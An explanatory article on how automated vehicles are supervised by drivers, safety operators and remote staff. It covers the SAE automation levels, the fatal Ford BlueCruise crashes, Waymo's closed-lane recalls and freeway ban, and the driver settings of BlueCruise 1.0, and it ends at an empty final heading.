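# Human supervision of automated vehicles: why it is needed, who sets it, and how it fails

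## What does it mean to supervise an automated vehicle, and who does it?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving for sustained stretches. The software is narrow AI, meaning that it does only one kind of task, and it is one of the more dangerous kinds in everyday use. When a program misreads a medical scan, a doctor usually has time to look again, but a car at 75 mph covers about 110 feet every second, so a mistake in steering or braking can kill people before anyone can correct it.

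Nearly every automated vehicle on public roads depends on a person, who may be in the driver's seat, in another seat or at a desk miles away. The supervision requirement specifies how closely that person must watch while the system drives, how fast they must respond, and what happens if they don't. In some cars the person behind the wheel must watch the road at every moment, while in others they may watch a film.

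### The driving task and the levels

Engineers and regulators mostly describe these arrangements with the levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers. The levels are based on the driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This task includes steering, controlling speed, and the harder job of noticing objects and events on the road, working out what they are, and responding to them. It doesn't include choosing a destination.

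SAE treats fallback as a separate function. Fallback is the response when something fails, or when the vehicle is about to leave the conditions for which its maker designed the system. A system may drive down a highway perfectly well and still have no reliable way of getting the car out of traffic after its radar breaks. The level depends on who holds each piece of the work:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching for hazards and responding | Fallback |
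|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation (Level 2) | System | Driver | Driver |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | System | System | Person who must take over on request |
| High automation (Level 4) | System | System | System |

Level 1 systems handle steering or speed but not both, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere that a typical human can. The Level 2 row lists "driver", although the system does part of the job by detecting lane lines and many of the vehicles ahead. The driver has to do the rest because the system cannot recognise some events.

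Every Level 2 to 4 system has an operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz that German regulators approved in late 2021, had a very small operating domain. According to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, the system worked only up to 64 km/h (40 mph), in congested highway traffic, in daylight and good weather, on roads with high-definition maps. Level 3 and Level 4 systems check such limits themselves and will not engage outside them. At Level 2, the driver has to judge whether it is appropriate to switch the system on.

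When a trip cannot go on, the vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. It might stop on the shoulder, or in its current lane if nothing better is possible. A Level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without help. A Level 3 system may manage it in some places, such as where the shoulder is empty, but its maker cannot guarantee it everywhere. At Level 2, the driver must bring the vehicle to this condition.

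### The four posts

The driver of a Level 2 car has to notice hazards, vehicle faults and the system's own errors, including hazards the system has missed. The driver is not guaranteed a warning and has only as much time to react as the traffic allows. Under SAE's standard, the driver takes over immediately whenever necessary. The standard does not require the vehicle to do anything if the driver stops watching, though makers add their own safeguards. With BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, looking away from the road for more than five seconds triggers a series of alerts. If the driver ignores them all, the car slows to 6.2 mph or stops, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

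The user of a Level 3 car may look away from the road. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user and requires only receptivity, not monitoring. It compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which doesn't require watching the alarm. The user must notice a request to take over, or a failure that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre. According to 凤凰网, the user could watch videos or play games with Mercedes's Drive Pilot engaged, and Mercedes took responsibility for crashes.

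A Level 3 system must keep driving for "at least several seconds" after requesting that the user take over, and SAE gives no more exact figure. If the user still does not respond, some vehicles may brake to a controlled stop in their lane and turn on their hazard lights. SAE describes this as an additional strategy and does not count it as reaching a minimal risk condition.

Companies also pay safety operators to ride in vehicles that they are testing or have only just put into service. Much like a Level 2 driver, the operator must notice hazards, notice when the system is handling them badly, and step in without a guaranteed warning. If the operator misses something, the only protection left on board is the system under test. Where the operator sits also matters. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the robotaxi pilot that Tesla began in Austin, Texas,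 in June 2025, with the safety operator in the passenger seat and remote staff who could observe and potentially intervene. SAE's definition of an in-vehicle driver assumes a seat within reach of the steering wheel and pedals, so it does not fit an operator in the passenger seat.

Remote workers can do several different jobs, and researchers have used the same words for different ones. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tries to sort them out. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or permission and the vehicle keeps doing the driving. In SAE's example, a Level 4 car stops for an object too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. A slow answer may delay the car and block a lane, but the vehicle must be able to stay safe without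 an answer.

A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes in real time. They must notice whatever a driver in the car would need to notice, and have no more time to react, but they rely on screens and a wireless link. If the driver or the link fails, the vehicle needs a way to stop by itself. Shi and colleagues also discuss remote intervention, in which a remote worker releases a waiting vehicle or orders a safe stop without steering it.

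Under SAE's definitions, a system that relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, is Level 3 rather than Level 4. A Level 4 service can have many remote staff, as long as its vehicles can always stop safely without a response from them.

### A stopped car in the lane ahead, at night

Suppose a car has stopped in a highway lane after dark and an automated vehicle is approaching it from behind. At Level 2, the driver must see the stopped car and act, whether or not the system detects it.

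Two crashes show what can happen when drivers don't supervise properly. On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mustang Mach-E running hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a San Antonio highway at 74.7 mph. Eight days later another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The two crashes killed three people in the stopped cars. The NTSB found that in both crashes neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact. The San Antonio driver had looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds of the last five, and at the central screen for the rest. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. In both places the driver of a car just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstruction moments earlier, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control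 and hit a barrier.

The Fords themselves did little to detect stopped cars, partly by design. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford worried about false detections and sudden needless braking. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect emergency braking systems of that generation to react in such conditions. So at that speed and at night, detecting a stopped car was almost entirely the driver's job. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

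At Level 3, the system must detect the stopped car and brake or steer around it. The user has no duty to watch the road. If the system finds no way past, it issues a request, and the user then has those several seconds to take over and steer around the car. If the user has fallen asleep, the vehicle may stop in its lane, leaving a second stationary car on the same dark road. Drive Pilot could not have been in use here because night and highway speed were both outside its operating domain, so a human would already have been driving.

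At Level 4, the system must detect the stopped car, avoid it, and reach a minimal risk condition if it cannot continue. A passenger has nothing to do, but a safety operator on board must also see the stopped car and act if the system does not, much like the driver in San Antonio. A remote assistant is not responsible for preventing the collision and would normally get involved only after the vehicle has stopped, to look at the camera images and perhaps suggest a path around the car. A remote driver would have to spot the stopped car on a screen and brake.

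### What is on the road in late 2026

Several large makers offer Level 2 systems, and the newer ones cover whole journeys. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes one new Level 2 system, Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro, as able to drive through a city from start to destination, provided that the driver supervises directly and keeps hands on the wheel. Mercedes's hands-free highway feature will reach the United States in spring 2027.

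The European carmakers that championed Level 3 have pulled back from it. Mercedes left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the new S-Class, launched in January 2026, and the revised EQS. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW does not offer its system on the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, though development continues. Stellantis, the group that owns Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its own system before selling it, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

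China, by contrast, is moving toward Level 3 automation. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported on 3 December that the carmaker BYD has several Level 3 test cars on the road under a permit that allows up to 120 km/h (75 mph). Volkswagen has begun public-road tests in Hefei and wants its technology ready by 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). The government has also published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

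Waymo is the clearest example of Level 4. Its cars carry paying passengers without a human driver in several American cities. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, its Austin service began in March 2025, and Waymo enlarged the mapped-out service area in stages. Mercedes is testing Level 4 S-Class prototypes on public roads in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese company Momenta, but Mercedes's technology chief does not expect production Level 4 cars until after 2030.

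### Why the level does not measure quality

The manufacturer assigns a vehicle's automation level according to how it intends the work to be divided, and SAE rejects treating a higher level as a better score. SAE also holds that no complete set of tests could establish the level from outside. Poor performance does not change the level. A Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still classified as the fallback-ready user. A prototype that its maker intends as Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver watches it constantly.

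A higher level of automation can be easier to engineer than a lower one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because almost nothing can get in their way. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology.

A more capable system can require more supervision. Mercedes gave up a Level 3 system that worked in daytime traffic jams and turned to a Level 2 system that changes lanes, obeys traffic lights and makes turns across a city. The newer system does much more, but the driver has to watch it much more. The industry calls such products "L2++", though SAE rules out in-between levels because they blur who is responsible for what. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a car that performs the whole driving task to its destination while the driver continuously monitors it. When nothing goes wrong, it can look like Level 4 to a passenger, but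 it is Level 2 because the manufacturer still relies on the driver to catch the system's mistakes.

Makers also have commercial reasons to prefer the lower level. At Level 3, the company takes on part of the driver's responsibility and faces higher testing costs and more legal risk, according to 凤凰网's account of the European retreat. SAE presents its levels as technical categories with no legal force of their own. But NTSB notes that the US road-safety regulator has adopted them in all its publications and regulatory actions, so a maker's choice of label can have regulatory consequences.

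## Why do these systems still need people?

Most miles of driving resemble other miles, and software now handles those well. Companies still rely on people for the miles that don't.

### Situations that nobody prepared for

Engineers call rare driving events the "long tail". Each kind of event is very rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet regularly encounters them. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the range of possible driving situations as effectively unbounded, so engineers can spend years writing rules for odd cases that human drivers handle by intuition. Training a model on recordings of human drivers only partly helps, because the recordings contain few or no examples of a given rare event, and the drivers in them may have reacted inconsistently.

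Testing has the same gap, since a test team can only stage situations it has thought of or that some car has already met. Tests can therefore miss situations that would be familiar to most experienced drivers, such as a dead traffic light or a flooded road. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators, that the combination of circumstances was "a novel challenge" for its fleet. Four months later, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. The company changed its operations the same day and recalled its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator.

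### Errors that raise no alarm

Rare events are more dangerous because the software does not always detect when it can't handle a situation. If it did, it could hand over to the driver, or stop and ask a remote assistant. A confidence score reflects how well a scene matches patterns the model learned in training, and a strange scene can match a familiar pattern very well. If a model classifies a coned-off lane as open with high confidence, the score will not prompt the car to slow down.

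Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a design that the chipmaker NVIDIA developed with Mercedes, in which a learned driving model runs alongside a conventional rule-based system. An evaluator monitors the learned model's confidence in real time and switches to the rule-based system if that confidence drops. This should help when a scene confuses the model, but it helps much less when the model is confidently wrong, because its confidence stays high and the evaluator doesn't switch.

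Warnings to drivers have the same weakness. Version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, issues intervention prompts significantly less often than earlier versions did, which Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute to greater model confidence. Fewer prompts could mean that the system makes fewer errors or that more of the remaining errors come without warning, and a count of prompts can't distinguish between the two. A Level 2 driver therefore has to watch the road rather than rely on prompts.

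### Missing a hazard or braking for nothing

Other failures come from a choice that engineers make knowingly. They have to decide how much sensor evidence of an obstacle in the lane is enough to make the car brake. With a low threshold, the car brakes for bridges and road signs, while with a high one it sometimes fails to brake for a stopped car. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but with the same sensors, reducing one increases the other.

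To avoid needless braking, for example, Ford accepted that above 65 mph its cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors had detected it moving earlier.

An object that was moving at 60 mph a few seconds ago is almost certainly a vehicle. An object that has not moved since it was detected may be a stopped car, but it may also be an overhead sign or a guard rail on a bend, and a car passes far more of those. Suppose a car passes 10,000 harmless fixed objects for every stopped vehicle in its lane. A detector that wrongly reacts to one in 1,000 of the harmless objects will make the car brake needlessly ten times for every stopped vehicle.

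Speed makes the decision harder because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Under firm braking, a car needs about 230 feet to stop from 65 mph and about 300 feet from 75 mph. The software therefore has to decide whether to brake while the object is still far away and the evidence is weaker. A mistaken stop at these speeds also risks a rear-end collision.

The presence of a driver affects where a maker sets the threshold for braking. At Level 2, a missed hazard should in theory be harmless because the driver will brake, whereas needless braking can cause a rear-end crash before the driver has time to override it. The maker therefore has a reason to accept more misses and rely on the driver to brake when the system doesn't. A Level 4 developer has no driver to rely on, so it needs sensors good enough to keep both misses and needless braking rare.

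Better equipment can reduce how much these systems rely on people. According to the NTSB, a recently issued federal safety standard covers situations like those in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes.

### Written rules and learned driving

How well a supervisor can anticipate mistakes depends partly on how engineers built the software. The traditional design is a chain of separate modules. One identifies objects, another predicts where they will move over the next several seconds, another plans a path, and the last turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers write many of the rules by hand, although individual modules often use machine learning too.

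End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one large model that turns camera images and other data into steering and acceleration. Tesla made the change in 2024 with version 12 of its system, eliminating thousands of lines of hand-written code, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. In the two-stage training they describe, the model first learns to imitate competent human drivers. Developers then look for situations it handles badly, generate more of them in simulation, and reward the model for results such as wider safety margins and fewer interventions. They argue that this second stage could make a car safer than a human driver in rare situations, though poorly designed rewards and unrealistic simulations can limit the gain.

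A hand-written rule has limits that a manufacturer can state in the owner's manual. For example, a driver who read that the car does not slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph would know when to take most care. When something goes wrong, engineers can often trace the fault to one module and fix it there. But nobody can foresee every way thousands of rules will interact on a busy street. Nebot and Berrio Perez associate Tesla's older software with abrupt and hesitant manoeuvres, which are hard for a driver to anticipate.

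Learned driving is easier to anticipate in ordinary traffic because the model copies human habits of lane position and merging, and the screen can show the planned path before the car moves. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that this makes the driver's expectations match the car's behaviour and builds trust.

Automated driving systems have trouble in unusual situations, and their code doesn't specify which situations the driving model can handle. That depends on training data the driver has never seen, and a software update can change it. Drivers can learn some weaknesses because they recur, such as preparing too late for a turn across several lanes or obeying a part-time speed limit outside its hours. Other weaknesses appear without warning, and smooth driving can hide them. Someone who sees a car merge as well as a good human driver may assume that it will respond to a police officer equally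 well.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Police officers and road crews often suspend normal traffic rules with cones, gestures or their own vehicles. Waymo's Level 4 cars repeatedly had trouble with these situations in 2026.

On 11 April one Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, gives two possible causes for the Bay Area cases: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better cameras would not fix the second. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told a local television station that it reached 70 mph in the construction lane and that nobody was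 picking up. He and his fiancée felt "completely helpless", The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. The new version improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after another software update, which Waymo released on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also cited three cars entering a construction closure on US Route 101, but *California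 bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this to 5 November.

In the same period, a Waymo met a rolling road block on Interstate 280 in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*). In a rolling road block, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, perhaps so a crew can clear debris ahead. The Waymo tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the manoeuvre as a newcomer to California, but slowing down anyway. Drivers were plainly not meant to pass a police car swerving about with its lights on. Hogan argues more broadly that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following, and that people improvise order when the usual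 signals fail.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, under both its deployment and its testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). A spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. By 17 November Waymo had paused freeway driving across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that only five of the company's 13 operating areas had included freeways.

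Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. It is still working on a remedy for the problem with closed lanes and is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. People are supervising the system by restricting where it drives, without watching any particular car.

The other recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been obeying an officer until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November. Its cars had earlier made a similar mistake with school buses, moving again before the bus had finished its stop, which led to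 the recall documented in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

One way to test whether a system needs a human supervisor would be to let it drive until its record is long enough to judge. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how long that would take.

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is tiny. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a developer needs enough miles without a fatal crash that a car with rate r would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so n is about 3/r. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the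 data that Kalra and Paddock used. To show a rate below that, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death.

In 2016, driving 275 million miles seemed hopeless because a hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than twelve years. By February 2026, Waymo's fleet was covering over four million miles a week, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). At four million miles a week, the same distance takes about 16 months.

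That would support only the claim that the cars are no deadlier than the average human driver, and only if they had no fatal crashes. With one fatal crash, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles, or 109 weeks. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 42 years at Waymo's February pace. A safer fleet would need even longer because deaths would occur less often.

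The formula also assumes that the driver and the roads stay the same. Waymo changes its software often, and strictly speaking the mileage count should restart with each new version, although it would be odd to ignore all the earlier evidence. City streets in a few metropolitan areas are a poor sample of American roads, and 275 million mostly ordinary miles may include very few rolling road blocks.

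Level 2 systems are also hard to evaluate because a clean safety record depends on both the driver and the system. No number of supervised miles can show by itself that the system would have driven safely without the driver.

### A good average and strange mistakes

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats in reporting the November recalls. It comes from comparing Waymo's crash rate per mile with what the company calls statistically comparable human benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than a count of deaths can yet provide, because injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference shows up after fewer miles.

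The result depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. An average includes drunk drivers and old cars with no safety technology. Nebot and Berrio Perez illustrate this with Tesla's figures for its supervised Level 2 system. Cars using it travelled about seven times as far between major collisions as the American average, but only 1.7 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Police records can bias the comparison the other way by understating how often humans crash, since people leave many minor crashes unreported.

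The 95% reduction is Waymo's own calculation, and serious crashes are rare, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. But even if a fairer baseline cut Waymo's advantage about fourfold, as it did Tesla's, Waymo's rate would still be only around a fifth of the human rate. The evidence is weaker for freeways, which most of Waymo's operating areas never included.

This is consistent with the DMV's finding, because an average weights each situation by how often it occurs, and closed lanes are a tiny part of driving. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have covered about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. Eleven closed-lane incidents is about one every two million miles, and probably less often, since the fleet had grown since February. The rate per freeway mile must be higher. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so they didn't add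 to its crash count, but they still put road crews in danger.

Software also fails for different reasons than people do. It eliminates some of the most common causes of human crashes, such as drinking and texting, but it can fail at something that most drivers find obvious. Because every car runs much the same software, one weakness can also appear in many places at once, whereas seven human drivers would be unlikely to steer between the cones on the same day.

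### Help on request

Waymo argues that its cars need advice from people but not constant supervision. Its remote assistants answer specific requests from the driving system instead of continuously monitoring the vehicles, and the system can reject their advice. Waymo says the typical one-way connection delay is 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

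The rarity of the mistakes supports this arrangement. At the rough rate above, someone watching a single car that averages 30 mph would wait about 67,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work, to see one closed-lane incident. They would then have to react within seconds. Paying thousands of people to do this would be very expensive, and they probably wouldn't stay alert.

But help on request works only when the software detects that it needs help. NHTSA's recall report describes 13 cars entering construction zones in April and May and mentions no requests for help. Waymo's remedy in June included better advance information about planned closures and more scope for remote assistance once a car had entered a construction zone, but it didn't assign a person to watch each car. Both measures were in place before the incidents resumed in October.

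## Which parts of supervision are fixed, and which can the user change?

A passenger in a Waymo has no control over how the company supervises the car, but the driver of a Level 2 car has some. With Ford's BlueCruise, for example, the driver can't turn off the camera that checks where they are looking, but they can set a cruising speed well above the limit. In the first version, they could also switch off emergency braking. A driver who picks a higher speed has less time to notice a hazard, and may be going too fast for the car's safety systems to help.

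### Who decides what

The law can set minimum requirements for both the system and the person using it, but American law requires very little at Level 2. At a hearing on 31 March 2026, NTSB vice chair Michael Graham said that the government has no clear standards for these systems and that they can therefore vary greatly between carmakers, according to the Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety*.

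European regulators get more involved in the details. According to a presentation by Nold (2023), who worked on driver assistance at Ford's European arm, BlueCruise was approved at the time on divided highways in Great Britain, Germany and Spain, without tunnels, toll areas or tight curves. That came to about 61,000 of 65,000 km of highway. Ford could include or exclude whole countries, so a driver going from Germany into France would presumably have lost hands-free driving at the border.

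Within the law, the manufacturer decides where the system will engage, how fast it will go, and how long the driver may look away before an alert. The driver can't change these rules, but the manufacturer can.

Some of the rules rely on behaviour that software learns from examples. To enforce a rule about watching the road, a car needs software that works out from a camera image where the driver is looking. Developers usually train this software on many pictures of faces, and nobody writes down exactly which combinations of glasses, shadows and half-closed eyes count as watching the road.

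The operator of a driverless fleet also decides things such as how many remote assistants are on duty and which roads the cars use. Waymo, for example, took its cars off freeways in November. A private car has no fleet operator, so its owner or driver chooses the remaining settings, within the manufacturer's limits.

A driver can still undo all of this, for example by driving drunk in a car with a good camera and sensible limits. Drivers can also be stricter than the rules require. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, has said that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids lane centring because "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted."

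### Between hard-coded and user-defined

"Hard-coded" and "user-defined" are the ends of a range, and many features fall in between. On the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the model in both fatal BlueCruise crashes, Ford set automatic emergency braking to be on by default. The driver could turn it off, but it came back on the next time the car started. The driver couldn't turn off the forward collision warning, but could adjust its timing. The driver could also choose how far the cruise control would exceed the speed limit, up to 20 mph over.

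BlueCruise's five-second count is fixed, but it starts only when the software detects that the driver has looked away, and the software can be wrong. Ford tells owners that they may get "watch the road" warnings while they are watching the road if sunglasses, a face mask or headgear hides their face from the camera. The software can also miss that a driver has looked away, so the driver can look away for much longer than five seconds before the count ends. In the Philadelphia crash, the system recorded with high confidence that the driver was attentive when she was probably looking at a phone.

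Manufacturers can also change fixed rules through over-the-air updates. Many newer cars download these through a mobile or Wi-Fi connection, so their limits may change overnight. According to Ford's list of BlueCruise versions, 1.3 handles narrow lanes and curves better and 1.4 slows the car for more curves, both so that drivers can stay hands-free for longer. Ford gives no dates for these updates and advises owners to keep automatic updates on. Conway (2026) reported in *Ford is Planning Huge BlueCruise Update for Some F-150 Drivers* that another update would greatly extend the operating domain of 2024 pickups that customers already owned.

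A software update can relax a rule or tighten it. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) reports that BlueCruise 1.4 recently began to allow hands-free driving while towing on the 2027 F-150. But Ford now requires drivers to have emergency braking on to use version 1.4 or later, according to *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* (Noble). Safety recalls can also be carried out through software updates, as when Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add safeguards to Autopilot, its older Level 2 system.

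One drawback of software updates is that a driver's knowledge goes out of date. Someone who has learned where the system usually hands back control may have to learn it again, and the settings screen doesn't always show what changed. One Ford update made the cruise control slow down before curves but left the setting under its old name, which was to be corrected in a later update.

Updates can't change everything, either. The two Mach-Es that crashed in 2024 were running their factory software, which the NTSB describes as the most recent version at the time. Updates also can't add sensors. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford will introduce its second-generation BlueCruise on a new electric pickup with new hardware. That version should handle interchanges and merges from on-ramp to off-ramp, but the driver will still have to supervise.

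### The settings in BlueCruise 1.0

The first version of BlueCruise had two modes. In hands-free mode, the driver could let go of the wheel on mapped highways that Ford calls Blue Zones. In hands-required mode, the car still steered within its lane, but the driver had to keep hold of the wheel. If the car felt no force on the wheel for 15 seconds, it displayed a warning. These were the main rules and settings on the 2022 Mach-E:

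| Item | Who controlled it | What BlueCruise 1.0 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Roads for hands-free mode | Ford | Mapped highways with entry and exit ramps, within limits on lane width and curves |
| Roads for hands-required mode | Ford | Any type of road, if it had clear lane markings and suitable lanes and curves |
| Top speed, hands-free | Ford | 80 mph |
| Top speed, hands-required | Ford | 113 mph |
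| Watching the road | Ford | Required in both modes |
| Forward collision warning | Ford, except for its timing | Always on |
| Cruise speed | Driver | Any speed up to the mode's maximum |
| Automatic emergency braking | Driver, for one trip at a time | On at every start; BlueCruise still worked with it off |
| Intelligent cruise control, which follows speed limits | Driver | On or off |
| Speed tolerance in intelligent cruise control | Driver, within Ford's range | Up to 20 mph above or below the detected limit |
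| Automatic emergency call after a crash | Driver | Off until the driver turned it on and paired a phone |
| Sharing data with Ford | Owner | Consent required at first; the owner could withdraw later and keep BlueCruise |

The NTSB called the 113 mph limit "clearly excessive" because it is well above the speeds covered by European tests or the coming federal standard on emergency braking. The limit is also strange because it applied in the mode with fewer restrictions on where drivers could use it.

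Some settings changed what the driver had to do. If a driver in hands-free mode pressed the accelerator and went above 80 mph, the car switched to hands-required mode, and the driver had to hold the wheel again. The same switch could happen at lower speeds. Ford's records cover about ten minutes of the San Antonio trip, ending five and a half minutes before the crash. During those ten minutes the car changed mode repeatedly, and twice it displayed a message to hold the wheel as hands-free mode ended. The driver responded within two seconds both times. He was evidently able to follow prompts, but a few minutes later he was looking at the navigation screen instead of the stopped car ahead.

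Hands-free mode also required a subscription, although both cars that crashed came with three free years. Without a subscription, the driver could still use lane centring and adaptive cruise control with hands on the wheel.

The data setting affects both the user's privacy and what investigators can learn after a crash. Ford's wireless records showed the NTSB that both drivers received alerts to look at the road in the last half-minute before impact. The cars' own modules kept only a few seconds of data, so if the owners had withdrawn their consent, investigators might never have learned of those alerts.

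### The Philadelphia crash

Early on 3 March 2024, a Toyota Prius broke down in the left lane of Interstate 95 near Philadelphia's Betsy Ross Bridge. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m., the Prius's driver was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver was getting out.

They were in a long-term work zone, although nobody was working there that night. Pennsylvania's transportation department had narrowed the lanes from 12 feet to 11 and reduced the speed limit from 55 mph to 45, with signs at four points over the last mile. BlueCruise usually becomes unavailable where roadworks close or narrow a lane, but 11 feet was still wide enough for it, and Ford had no rule against using hands-free mode in work zones.

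A 23-year-old woman was approaching in a Mach-E, having entered the highway about three and a half miles earlier. She switched on hands-free mode 86 seconds before the crash, at 78 mph, and passed the first 45 mph sign about 50 seconds before the crash. With 26 seconds left, the car alerted her to look at the road, and three seconds later the system recorded that her eyes were back on it.

During the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring system classified her as attentive. But a photograph its camera took two seconds before impact shows her forearms near the wheel and a dark, rectangular object in her left hand. The NTSB concluded that the object was probably a phone, which she was holding in her line of sight to the road. She wasn't calling or texting anyone at the time, but investigators could not examine the phone to see whether she was using it for something else.

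She was also drunk when she crashed, with a blood alcohol level that the NTSB estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood test also found cannabis, but the collection time was not recorded, so the result could not show how much the drug had affected her. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph.

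The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph when it hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. As the stopped cars moved forward, they struck a passing Toyota Corolla. Both men on the road died. The Ford's driver had minor injuries, and the Corolla's driver was unhurt.

The driver had left emergency braking on, but the sensor data didn't meet the system's threshold for braking. Two seconds before impact, the sensors were tracking a moving vehicle about 233 feet ahead, probably the car that had just swerved around the obstruction. They first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet away, with a confidence level of zero. Emergency braking required a level of five, the highest on the scale. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to respond.

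The car started an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the crash. The call took several attempts and about seven minutes to get through, and the NTSB couldn't confirm that Philadelphia's emergency services received it.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB said the driver failed to respond to the stopped vehicles because of alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, probably from her phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It said her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed control with BlueCruise contributed to the crash. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. The case had no trial date as of 31 March 2026, according to the Associated Press.

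### How much difference the speed settings made

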